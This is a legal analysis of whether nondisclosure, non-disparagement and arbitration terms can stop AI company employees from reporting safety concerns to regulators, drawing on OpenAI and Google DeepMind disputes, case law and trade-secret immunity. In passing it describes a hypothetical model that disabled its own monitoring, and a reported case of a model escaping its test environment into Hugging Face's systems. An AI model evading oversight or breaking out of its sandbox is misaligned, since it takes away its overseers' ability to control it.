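# Whether Arbitration Clauses and Nondisclosure Agreements Can Stop AI Workers from Reporting Safety Concerns to Regulators

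## What AI workers sign, and the three legal questions it raises

AI companies ask their staff to sign contracts that contain nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) and arbitration clauses. An NDA forbids a worker to reveal the company's confidential information. An arbitration clause sends disputes between the worker and the company to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Both are common in the technology industry, and courts enforce them for most purposes. They matter to the public when an employee learns that an AI system is dangerous and wants to tell a government body, because the people who first learn of such dangers usually work for the company and have signed these contracts.

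Whether these agreements can stop an employee from reporting a safety concern depends on where she works, what she reports and who receives the report. No single US statute settles the question. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal law protects private-sector workers mostly when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most state laws protect only reports that someone has broken the law. An AI model can behave alarmingly without anyone having broken a law, so these limits cause more trouble for AI workers than for, say, accountants.

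### The terms

An NDA restricts the sharing of confidential information, and it normally still applies after the job ends. Its scope depends on how it defines "confidential". At an AI company, that definition can include test results, incident logs and internal arguments about safety. Someone who has signed only an NDA may still call her employer reckless, as long as she reveals nothing confidential.

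A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based entirely on public facts. Journalists often confuse these clauses with nondisclosure agreements. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, for instance, uses "NDA" for what is actually a non-disparagement clause. The difference matters legally because a rule that lets a worker give trade secrets to an official does not, by itself, affect a promise never to criticise the company.

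A release is a promise to give up legal claims against the company, usually in return for money or equity on leaving. It covers past events, such as unpaid wages or an unlawful dismissal, and does not by itself stop a worker from speaking. But companies tend to put the release in the same document as other promises, so a worker who wants the money or equity has to accept those too.

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, meaning shares or share-like units that "vest" (become the worker's own) over several years. An equity forfeiture term lets the company cancel or withhold equity if the worker does something the contract names or declines to sign something. The harshest versions cover equity that has already vested. Forfeiture is a far easier sanction for the company than a lawsuit, because the company keeps the equity unless the worker takes legal action to get it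 back.

The worker and the company agree to an arbitration clause before any dispute arises, typically in the worker's first week. The arbitrator is a private decision-maker, the hearing is usually closed, and the losing side has very little right of appeal. The clause does not restrict speech, but it prevents a worker who later has a legal claim from bringing it in open court.

Two rarer terms deal directly with reporting to the government. The first is a waiver of whistleblower awards. Some agencies pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties that their information produces; the best known is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. A worker who signs the waiver may still report but gives up the payment, one of the few things that might make up for a wrecked career. The second is a duty to notify, which requires the worker to tell the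 company, or get its consent, before speaking to an agency. If the contract requires only notice, she is still formally free to report. In either case, the company learns who is about to report before the agency does.

A well-drafted contract includes a carve-out, a sentence saying that the contract's restrictions do not apply to reports to government. Many arguments about AI companies' agreements concern whether they included a carve-out and how much it covered.

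### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-documented case comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting in its governance and safety teams for two years and announced his resignation in April 2024. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, gives the fullest account of what followed. On 11 May, in a comment on the web forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo confirmed that he had refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement OpenAI gave him when he left. He expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth by refusing. News outlets later estimated the equity's value at $1.7 million to $2 million.

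Six days after that comment, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper published an investigation of OpenAI's exit papers. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, she reported that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. According to AIWI, the agreement also prohibited anything that might damage the company's finances or reputation.

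A leaked letter from OpenAI's termination papers said that departing staff who held vested units, the company's form of equity, were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. The blogger Hasnain reproduces the line from Vox's follow-up story. Such releases are common, but this one came with the lifetime non-disparagement term, so departing staff could keep equity they had already earned only by promising never to disparage the company. Some former employees had only seven days to sign, according to Business Insider's account of the Vox report, and OpenAI pushed back against at least two who asked for more time.

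The secrecy term had an effect of its own, since people who signed could not warn the colleagues who would leave after them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post about the affair, argues that *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*

Public statements by former employees that they are free to criticise the company would help outsiders infer who might still be barred from doing so. According to the post, OpenAI had prevented hundreds of former employees from ever criticising it, and many current employees did not know this was happening.

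Accounts differ on how long the practice had gone on. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the language dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it only about a month before. AIWI traces the practice to 2017. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised publicly for the equity provision, writing "i did not know this was happening and i should have" in a post reprinted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then obtained company documents bearing his signature and Kwon's, which Gizmodo took to suggest that Altman did know. The signatures cast doubt on his statement, but they don't establish what he had read.

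OpenAI quickly backed down after the first Vox article. It contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and Altman wrote the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. In a memo, the company gave former employees the same assurance, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from it, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them.

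That left the ordinary NDAs in place. Kokotajlo had pointed out that he was "still under confidentiality obligations" from when he joined. There is also some doubt about how many people OpenAI released. AIWI counts five who have publicly said they were released, while by one estimate more than 500 may have signed. Lawfare observed at the time that a company's reversal does not change the law. Another developer could still have asked its staff to sign the same terms.

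As reported, the withdrawn papers banned causing financial or reputational damage and did not distinguish between audiences. Taken literally, the ban would cover a letter to a regulator as well as a newspaper interview, though a court might have read it differently.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI, and six of those, including four who still worked there, withheld their names. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group for free. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also said that ordinary whistleblower law did not help, because it protects people who report violations and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

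They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements that prevent criticism
- to create anonymous processes for reporting concerns
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and mentioned its anonymous hotline for staff. The following month, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's NDAs broke federal whistleblower law. The letter, by contrast, was largely about freedom to speak in public, so a law voiding every promise not to report to government would still have left many of its requests unmet.

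### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

In a similar dispute at Google DeepMind, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts and spoke to the BBC despite the terms of her own contract. She told the broadcaster that "in principle" she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life (Slashdot, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026). She spoke partly because she believed that stating facts is not criticism. That position is reasonable but risky, since the company's lawyers might read the clause differently. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that Liguori had always been ready for Google to fire her but considered a lawsuit a much greater risk.

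Her departure and that of another researcher led British colleagues to check their own contracts, where they found the same clause, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). The Washington Post covered the story on 3 November, relying on one employment contract and interviews with two current workers, as International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) notes. Nobody outside Google can therefore say with confidence how many people signed the clause. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, relays that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, which many had signed as a condition of getting the job.

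Google told the Post that it did not plan to enforce the agreement after employees leave. It had begun removing the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. Breese reports that a Google executive gave UK staff the same assurance that week about people who criticise the company after leaving. Staff still wanted the clause removed. One of them told the Post that if it was unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". On 1 December, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that the company was considering amending the existing contracts retroactively, but gave no source.

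A company's statement that it does not plan to enforce a term protects workers less than an amendment would, because the worker's promise stays in the contract and new managers can change the plan. Google's assurance also concerns former employees, so it does little for someone who wants to speak while keeping her job.

OpenAI presented its exit agreement when employees left, with their earned equity at stake. Google DeepMind's clause came at the start of the job, and the press accounts mention no threat to anyone's equity. Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other leading laboratory with a clause as restrictive. That may be true of contracts in late 2026, but OpenAI's 2024 exit papers were at least as severe. The published complaints about Google concern public criticism and do not describe the company using the clause against someone who went to a regulator.

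### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also had non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. When people began discussing them in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them. AIWI, which reports this statement, elsewhere describes a narrower promise not to enforce the agreements against employees who raise safety concerns. The narrower promise would not cover a former employee who criticized the company about something else.

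We have no contract from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but we do have its score in the AI Safety Index, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI developers. The index scored each company on whether it had said publicly that its agreements cannot block whistleblowing about safety. In the January 2026 edition, as AIWI reports it, Anthropic got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google got 7 each, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got zero. The zero means that xAI had published no such assurance, but it doesn't show what xAI's staff have signed. Google's 7 is also a reason for caution, since it was awarded ten months before newspapers reported the row over the lifetime clause.

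### Forbidding, punishing, deciding

Arguments about these contracts often mix up three legal questions: whether the contract can legally forbid the report, whether the company can legally punish the worker for making it, and who decides the dispute if the company does.

The question of validity is whether the contract may forbid the report. If the law makes a term void (without legal effect), the company should not be able to win damages for its breach or get a court order to stop the report. A term can be void for one purpose and still enforceable for others. For example, an NDA that cannot lawfully stop a worker from writing to a prosecutor may still stop the same worker from taking the same material to a competitor.

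Punishment is a separate question because an employer can often punish a worker without relying on the contract. Most American employment is "at will," meaning that the company may dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. A worker can therefore lose her job for reporting a concern even if her NDA is void, unless a rule against retaliation protects her. These rules cover demotion, lost equity and lawsuits as well as dismissal, but they usually apply only to a "protected disclosure," a report that qualifies because of who makes it, what it is about and who receives it.

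Even a worker whom the rule clearly covers has to show why the company acted. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is true, as is normal at the start of a retaliation case.

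The question of who decides arises only once there is a dispute. If the worker claims the company punished her unlawfully, an arbitration clause may send the claim to a private arbitrator. The arbitrator is supposed to apply the same law as a judge. But the public, including other employees with the same worry, may never hear about the case, and a mistaken ruling is very hard to overturn.

The answer to one question doesn't determine the answers to the others. A worker might have an unrestricted right to report but no protection from dismissal afterwards, in which case an arbitration clause hardly matters because she has no claim to arbitrate. Another might have a strong statutory claim but spend a year disputing whether a court or an arbitrator should hear it before anyone considers the facts.

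### Who receives the report

The answers depend more on who receives the information than on almost anything else. The law gives the most protection to reports made to government. A disclosure that would be safe in a letter to an agency can be a breach of contract if it is made to a journalist or the general public. The same applies to private evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR is not a public authority, so giving it confidential material without permission is disclosure to an outsider, even though it may understand a safety problem better than any official does.

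"Regulator" is best read broadly, as any government body that can receive a report. No single American agency oversees AI safety as a whole, so the right recipient depends on the facts. A worker would naturally go to the SEC if a company has misled investors about a risk, to federal prosecutors if someone may have committed a crime, or to an agency's inspector general about problems with a federal contract. In California, the Attorney General enforces SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, and the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents. Workers can also take almost any concern to legislators, as William Saunders, a Right to Warn signatory, did when he testified before the US Senate in September 2024. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and British law lists "prescribed persons" to whom workers can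 report particular kinds of concern.

### An evaluator with something to report

Suppose an evaluator at a large AI developer in California tests models for dangerous behaviour. In the logs, she finds that an unreleased model that the company uses internally disabled the software monitoring it. She tells her manager. The company turns the monitoring back on, keeps using the model and tells no one outside.

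She signed an NDA and an arbitration clause when she joined, and the NDA plainly covers the logs. If she resigns, the company will offer her a release with a non-disparagement clause, and she has equity she would like to keep. Nobody has been hurt. She isn't sure the company has broken any law, and she can't prove much without the documents.

In a similar real case, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that, under current American law, it is unclear whether an employee who saw that risk beforehand and reported it to a government body would have been protected.

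Much of the evaluator's legal position depends on details she may not think of as legal. It matters whether she describes the incident to the Attorney General from memory or attaches the logs, whether she is an employee or a contractor, and whether she does the work from London. If she sends the same account to a newspaper instead, she loses most of the rules that would have favoured her.

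## General rules that void a promise not to report to government

American judges refuse to enforce some contracts because enforcing them would harm the public. Lawyers call this the public-policy defence. It is the evaluator's most general protection because it doesn't depend on her industry or on any whistleblower statute. If the company sued her for breaking her NDA, she could admit signing it but argue that no court should enforce it against a report to government.

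### How a court applies the defence

The modern test comes from the Supreme Court's *Town of Newton et al. v. Rumery* (1987). A man facing criminal charges had promised not to bring related civil rights claims if the prosecutor dropped the charges. The Court held him to his promise, but said that a promise is unenforceable if the harm that enforcing it would do to a public policy outweighs the interest in enforcing it. The Court took this test from section 178 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow although it is not itself law.

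A judge first checks whether a statute allows or forbids people to sign away the right in question. If one does, it controls. If not, the judge has to identify the policy at stake, and many arguments fail at this step. The policy must be "well defined and dominant", a phrase from an earlier Supreme Court case that the Federal Circuit's *Fomby-Denson v. Department of the Army* (2001) applies. The judge has to find the policy in laws and past decisions, and can't rely on a general feeling that the public would benefit.

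The judge then weighs how badly this particular promise would damage the policy against the company's reasons for enforcing it. Companies nearly always cite the value of settling disputes. Under the Ninth Circuit's *United States ex rel. Green v. Northrop Corp* (1995), that value carries little weight once a substantial public interest is at risk. The company needs some further reason, because every settlement serves the interest in settling, and if that interest were sufficient, the test would never void a promise made in a settlement.

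### Settlements that bar talking to an agency

The First Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Astra USA, Inc.* (1996) is the case closest to an AI company's exit agreement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, was investigating three charges of sexual harassment at Astra. The company had settled with at least eleven employees who said they had suffered or seen harassment. In the settlements, these employees promised not to file a charge with the EEOC or help anyone who did, to release their own claims, and to keep the incidents and settlement terms secret.

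In May 1996 a former Astra employee told an EEOC investigator that she had relevant information but could not share it because of her settlement. The agency contacted ninety employees and heard back from twenty-six. The court noted that nobody had proved why the others did not respond, but it didn't need that proof to rule against Astra.

The First Circuit held that the promise not to assist the EEOC was void. Congress had given the EEOC the job of investigating discrimination, and the agency could hardly do that if victims and witnesses could not speak to it. Letting them speak would harm Astra very little by comparison, because the people it had paid still could not sue it for damages.

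An AI company could easily make two of Astra's arguments. The first was that employees had no need to volunteer information because the EEOC could always issue a subpoena, a legal order to give evidence. The court described this as a rule that employees "should speak only when spoken to" and rejected it. The second was that Astra no longer read its agreements as barring communication with the agency. The court answered that a company could not escape an injunction by reinterpreting its own aggressive drafting once it was challenged. A court might give the same answer to an AI developer that says, in the middle of a dispute, that its lifetime clause was never meant to cover regulators.

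The opinion also explains why paying a worker for her silence doesn't make the promise enforceable. She can sell her own claim for damages, but her right to communicate with the agency exists to protect the public, so in the court's words it is not "a right that an employer can purchase from an employee". The ruling also covered the confidentiality terms, so Astra could not use them to keep relevant information from the EEOC.

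The First Circuit called it a close question whether a promise not to *file* a charge is valid, and did not decide it. The court lifted the part of the lower court's order that covered that promise because the EEOC already had three charges open and could investigate fully without a fourth. The Fifth Circuit had held in 1987 that a worker cannot waive the right to file a charge, according to the National Law Review. The disagreement matters for the EEOC because it cannot investigate until somebody files a charge. It should matter less for an agency that can open an investigation on a tip.

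### Promises to conceal a crime

In *Fomby-Denson*, the employer made the report. Eloise Fomby-Denson worked for the US Army in Germany. The Army dismissed her, partly because it said the signature on a document extending her posting was forged. She challenged the dismissal and settled for $85,000 and a resignation on agreed terms. Less than a month later, the Army's lawyers reported the alleged forgery to the German police. She argued that this broke the settlement, which was supposed to end all differences between them and stay confidential.

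The Federal Circuit found the settlement ambiguous but said the ambiguity made no difference, because any term forbidding the Army to report a suspected crime would be unenforceable. The judges traced the public policy favoring the reporting of crimes to the thirteenth-century duty to raise the "hue and cry" against felons. They considered that policy strong enough to block enforcement even assuming that no statute or treaty required the Army to make this report.

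For a worker with an NDA, the most useful part of the opinion is an older case it relies on, *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Co.* (1972). A surveying company that had signed a nondisclosure agreement with a customer suspected the customer was taking another party's oil and gas, and told that party. The customer sued for breach and lost. The Tenth Circuit pointed out that enforcing the contract would force anyone in the same position to choose between keeping quiet about a possible crime and breaking the contract in the hope that the crime would eventually be proved. The protection therefore doesn't depend on a conviction. The first Restatement of Contracts (1932) likewise applied the rule whether the accused was innocent or guilty, and to minor as well as serious offences.

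The two cases apply beyond government contracts. *Lachman* was a dispute between private parties, and the Federal Circuit cited similar rulings from state courts in Texas, Alabama, Michigan and Massachusetts. The state rulings matter because state law usually governs private employment contracts. But all of these decisions concern crimes or suspected crimes, and none holds that a person may break an NDA to report something dangerous but lawful.

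### When the government already knows

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when someone has defrauded it, and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. Two cases address whether a worker who has signed a general release can still bring such a suit, known as a *qui tam* suit. At first, the cases seem to limit the right to report.

Michael Green, a criminal investigator at Northrop, said he had found that the company charged the Air Force twice for B-2 bomber equipment, and that it fired him for raising the issue. He sued and settled in April 1990 for $190,000, signing a release of all his claims. Nine months later, he filed a *qui tam* suit about the double charging. The government had not known of the allegations until then.

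The Ninth Circuit let the suit go ahead. Congress had offered whistleblowers a share of the recovery because it believed that the government would otherwise never hear about many frauds, and private releases would undo that incentive. Suppose a fraud would cost the company $1 million in court, of which the whistleblower could expect at most $300,000. A private payment between those two amounts would leave both of them better off, so both have reason to make a deal that the government never learns about.

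Northrop replied that the government had found out, investigated and declined to join the case. The court answered that the government found out only because Green sued, and that he would have had no reason to sue if releases like his were enforceable. Northrop also suggested that other employees could bring the claim. The judges thought this too uncertain to rely on, since there might be no such employees, and the company could buy releases from any there were.

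Two years later, the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *United States ex rel. Hall v. Teledyne Wah Chang Albany* (1997). Christopher Hall was an engineer at Teledyne, which made metal casings for nuclear fuel rods. He believed that a heat treatment meant to stop corrosion never got hot enough. In January 1991, he and the company each reported this concern to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inspected the process and could not substantiate it. The Department of Labor found that Teledyne had retaliated against Hall, but the company fired him anyway. He sued, settled in December 1993 for what the court called a substantial sum, and then filed a *qui tam* suit on the same facts.

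This time the court enforced the release, because the regulator had known of the allegations and looked into them before Hall signed, so enforcing his promise hid nothing. Other courts have followed this distinction. Crowell & Moring's *Tenth Circuit Enforces Release of Qui Tam Claim* (2009) describes a case against Lockheed Martin in which the Tenth Circuit enforced a release signed after the government had learned of the alleged fraud. The Fourth Circuit also enforced a release in *United States v. Purdue Pharma L.P.* (2010), and *Putting an End to False Claims Act Hush Money* (2015), a law review article, gives the earlier disclosure to the government as the reason.

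Under *Hall*, a worker who reports first and signs a broad release afterwards may lose the chance of a reward. The court did not hold that a company can enforce silence once the regulator knows. Hall had given up his own lawsuit and his share of any recovery, but nobody argued that he had to stop talking to the Commission. The court also noted that the government, which had signed nothing, could still sue Teledyne. Even Northrop had conceded that its release did not stop Green from coming forward with information.

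### The employer's best argument

The strongest version of the company's case has two parts, and only one of them has been properly answered.

Northrop told the Ninth Circuit that employers who cannot "buy complete peace" will settle fewer disputes, and that this would hurt hospitals and universities as well as defence contractors. It would also hurt workers, many of whom would rather have a cheque now than a three-year lawsuit. The court accepted that there would be some harm, but thought it would fall most heavily on the companies with the most fraud to hide, which is roughly what Congress wanted. The objection was easier to answer in *Astra*, because a worker who talks to an agency does not reopen her own settled claim.

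The second part is that an AI developer may legitimately fear a leak of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or of details about a security flaw. An NDA that became unenforceable whenever an employee felt worried would protect little. The outcomes in *Astra*, *Fomby-Denson*, *Green* and *Hall* did not depend on technical secrets, so these cases only partly answer this concern.

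The defence frees the worker to speak to particular recipients and leaves the rest of the contract in force. The order in *Astra* covered communication with the EEOC, and the court took no view on the promise not to help fellow employees with their claims. The Federal Circuit allowed the Army to send German officials whatever details it reasonably thought they needed, and said it would intervene only for "a clear abuse". A court that applied the same standard to an AI worker would probably let her describe a monitoring failure but not hand over a copy of the model's weights. Trade-secret law deals more fully with which documents she may disclose.

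### The evaluator's chances

How well the defence works for the evaluator, who found that a model had disabled its monitoring, depends on facts she may not have.

Suppose the company had assured a federal agency, to win a contract, that the monitoring could not be switched off. If people at the company knew this was false, the assurance may have been fraud on the government, and her position would be about as strong as this area of law allows. *Fomby-Denson* and *Lachman* protect a report of a suspected crime even if she is wrong about whether anyone is guilty.

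Suppose instead that the company didn't lie but failed to report an incident that a statute required it to report. That failure may not be a crime. *Astra* still supports voiding the promise, because the court did so even though the workplace discrimination law that the EEOC enforces mostly leads to civil claims rather than prosecutions. The court also described the allegations against Astra as unproven. If a legislature has given an agency a duty to enforce a law, a contract that hides evidence from that agency is hard to defend, even before anyone knows whether the evidence shows a violation.

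The hardest case is a worker who thinks the model is dangerous and wants to tell an official, but whose company broke no law. She has to name a well-defined policy, and "the public should hear about dangerous AI" sounds a lot like the general considerations that courts refuse to act on. She could point to statutes that protect AI workers or require safety reports as evidence that legislatures want this information to reach government. The company would answer that those statutes cover particular people and incidents, and that the legislature left everyone else out on purpose. In *Green*, Northrop made a similar argument from Congress's silence, and the Ninth Circuit rejected it because silence might equally mean that Congress never considered the question or preferred to leave it to judges. That reasoning helps her, but her position is still much weaker than in the other two cases, and I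 doubt any careful lawyer would promise her a win.

She would also find out whether the defence works only after the company had sued or threatened to sue. The defence would not protect her if the company fired her instead.

### Retaliation as a federal crime

Federal law (18 U.S.C. 1513(e)) makes it a crime to knowingly harm someone, with intent to retaliate, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Harm includes interfering with a person's job or livelihood. Congress passed the provision in 2002 as part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

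The statute covers employees and contractors in any industry. It extends to the "possible commission" of an offence, so the worker need not prove that a crime took place. But the information must relate to a federal offence, so the statute does not cover reports of a danger that involves no such offence. The worker must also report to a federal officer with authority to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offences, which includes an FBI agent but not the California Attorney General or a senator.

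The evaluator also cannot bring the criminal charge herself. A federal prosecutor has to decide that the case is worth bringing and then prove the company's motive beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction would not automatically get her job back. The statute may help her indirectly, in a dispute over her NDA. Because Congress has made it a crime to punish people for telling federal investigators about offences, a company will struggle to deny that a well-defined policy favours telling them.

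### Labour law and severance agreements

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees even if they have never joined a union. Section 7 gives non-supervisory employees the right to act together to improve their working conditions, including safety at work (Thompson Coburn, 2026). The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the Act.

In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the Board applied section 7 to severance agreements that a hospital had offered to eleven service employees it laid off. According to Hunton's *NLRB Rules Severance Agreements with Confidentiality Provisions Violate Employee NLRA Rights*, employees could not discuss the agreement with anyone, which would include the Board itself, and could not make statements that might harm the hospital, with no time limit. The Board held that these terms were unlawful and that offering them was a violation whether or not anybody signed.

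OpenAI's 2024 exit papers likewise combined secrecy with a lifetime ban on criticism. For staff covered by the Act, *McLaren Macomb* raises a serious objection to such terms. Adding a vague carve-out may not make them lawful. Buchalter's *Detrex Corp* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an NLRB judge found that a general sentence preserving section 7 rights did not cure the gag terms in a severance agreement.

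The *McLaren Macomb* precedent may not last. The NLRB's acting general counsel withdrew the agency's guidance on the case in February 2025, according to Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb* (2026). The Board continued to apply the decision. On 7 April 2026 it ruled unanimously against another employer's severance terms, but two of the three members said they would be open to reconsidering the precedent in a future case (NLRB weekly summary, 2026).

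In August the Senate confirmed a third Republican, a likely ally for those two members. Troutman's *2026 NLRB Update* (2026) notes that by tradition the Board needs three votes to overturn an important precedent. The general counsel, Crystal Carey, has asked the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in a pending case called *Valley Radiology*, according to Benesch (2026). Dinsmore's *NLRB’s General Counsel Highlights Current and Anticipated Precedential Challenges* (2026) points out that her request does not change the law. In September the new majority reversed its first precedent, which was about workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. No reported decision had overruled *McLaren Macomb* by late October 2026, but an AI worker relying on it should check that it still stands before signing anything.

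Even if the decision survives, it excludes many AI workers. Proskauer's *Drafter Beware* (2023) explains that the ruling does not apply to managers or supervisors. A researcher who uses her own judgment to hire, discipline or direct other people may well be a supervisor, whatever her title. The people who hear most about safety incidents are often senior enough to count as supervisors.

The Act also excludes independent contractors, such as a freelance tester whom the developer pays directly. This exclusion does not apply to someone who works at an AI company as an employee of a staffing firm. In April 2026 the Board found that Google had unlawfully refused to bargain with a union representing Accenture workers, in a case that treated the two companies as joint employers.

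The most important limit here is the subject of the complaint. Section 7 covers action for "mutual aid or protection", which means the interests of employees as employees. The same NLRB summary describes a case in which the Korean Resource Center fired a worker who had emailed an outside organisation to object that a mural the two groups were planning was racially and culturally offensive. The Board accepted that the email grew out of earlier group activity but dismissed the claim because the email was not for mutual aid or protection. The case did not involve AI, but the same reasoning applies to a complaint that a product will hurt the public, which is not, by itself, a complaint about working conditions.

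Section 7 probably covers the evaluator if she and two colleagues object that managers punish people who file incident reports, because they are acting together over how the company treats its staff. It probably doesn't cover her if she writes to the Attorney General on her own to say that the model is dangerous.

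## Which confidential documents a worker may hand over, and to whom

The public-policy defence may let the evaluator tell an official what she saw, but officials will take her account more seriously if she attaches the logs. Copying the logs exposes her to claims that talking does not. The company could sue her for disclosing its trade secrets, for breaking her NDA, or for taking its property. Congress dealt with the trade-secret claim in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It left the other two mostly to judges, who have treated workers harshly when they took many documents.

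Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights are an obvious example, and unpublished test results often qualify.

### The federal immunity

Congress put the immunity in section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It protects an individual from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade-secret law, provided that she discloses the secret:

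- in confidence
- to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney
- "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law"

The worker has to meet all of these conditions. The statute does not define "in confidence", but a private letter to the California Attorney General should qualify. Reading the logs aloud at a public hearing should not, so a worker who plans to testify before a legislature would be safer giving the documents to its staff privately beforehand and asking them to keep the material confidential.

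The list includes state and local officials, whom the criminal retaliation statute leaves out. The law used to exempt a report only if the government body had "lawful authority with respect to that violation", but Congress removed that condition in 2016. The change particularly helps AI workers, who may well guess wrong about which agency is responsible. The list does not include foreign officials, so a letter to the European Commission's AI Office would need some other protection.

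For most workers, a lawyer is probably the most useful recipient. The evaluator can show the logs to a lawyer before she decides whether to report anything, and the lawyer can tell her which pages an official would need. But her sole purpose must be to report or investigate a violation. If she gives her lawyer the logs to use as leverage for a bigger severance payment, the immunity may not cover her.

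The word "solely" could cause other problems. A worker who sends one copy to a prosecutor and keeps another for her next job plainly has a second purpose. A worker who is angry with her manager is in a better position, because she can resent him and still disclose the file only to report what he did. A company's lawyers would probably still argue that her resentment was a second purpose.

The violation can be of any law, civil or criminal, and the worker only has to suspect it. The evaluator meets this condition even if her honest suspicion that the company broke a reporting duty turns out to be wrong.

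### What the immunity leaves out

The immunity covers liability under trade-secret law, but an NDA is a contract, so a company can leave trade secrets out of its complaint and sue only for breach of the NDA. The worker would then rely on the public-policy defence, though she could cite the immunity as good evidence that Congress wants people to be able to report violations in confidence.

The immunity covers disclosing a secret, but the U.S. Code expressly withholds protection from "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". An evaluator who sends a government official the logs she uses every day is therefore much safer than one who borrows a colleague's password to get them.

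Nor does the immunity protect her from dismissal, which only a rule against retaliation can do.

A worker who copies documents only to report them faces little risk of prison. Section 1832 makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to copy a trade secret without authorization. But prosecutors must prove that she intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and that she intended to injure the owner or knew that she would. The risk is greater for someone who copies the files shortly before joining a rival.

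### Court filings and the notice in the contract

A worker may also put a trade secret in a complaint or another document filed in a lawsuit "or other proceeding" if she files it under seal, so that the public cannot read it. If she sues her employer for retaliating against her for reporting a suspected violation, a separate provision lets her give the secret to her attorney and use it in the case, as long as she seals every document containing it and discloses it only under a court order. If she files an exhibit containing the secret unsealed, even by mistake, she could lose her immunity for that disclosure.

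The retaliation provision refers to a "lawsuit" and a "court proceeding", terms that do not clearly cover a worker's claim if an arbitration clause has sent it to a private arbitrator. She could argue that arbitration is an "other proceeding" under the more general rule, but that rule requires filing under seal, and a private arbitrator has no public docket. Her lawyer would be wise to get a confidentiality order before producing the documents.

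Employers must include notice of the immunity in any contract with a worker that governs trade secrets or other confidential information. A reference to a company policy on reporting suspected violations is enough. The duty applies to contracts signed or updated after 11 May 2016, which includes practically every contract now in use at an AI company.

A company that doesn't give an employee the notice cannot collect exemplary damages or attorney fees from that employee in a federal trade-secret case. Exemplary damages are an extra award for wilful and malicious conduct, worth up to twice the ordinary damages. If a court put the company's loss at $1 million, the omission could reduce its maximum recovery from $3 million plus legal fees to $1 million. The NDA remains valid, and the company can still ask for an injunction. The penalty is therefore small, and it hardly matters to a company that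 relies on its contract to discourage reports and never expects to sue.

The worker has the immunity whether or not anyone told her about it, although she is less likely to use it if nobody did.

The statute counts contractors and consultants as employees, so the company must give them the notice too. The immunity covers any "individual", so it could protect a freelance tester or a member of METR's staff who saw a developer's secrets and took them to a prosecutor.

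### How courts have treated workers who took documents

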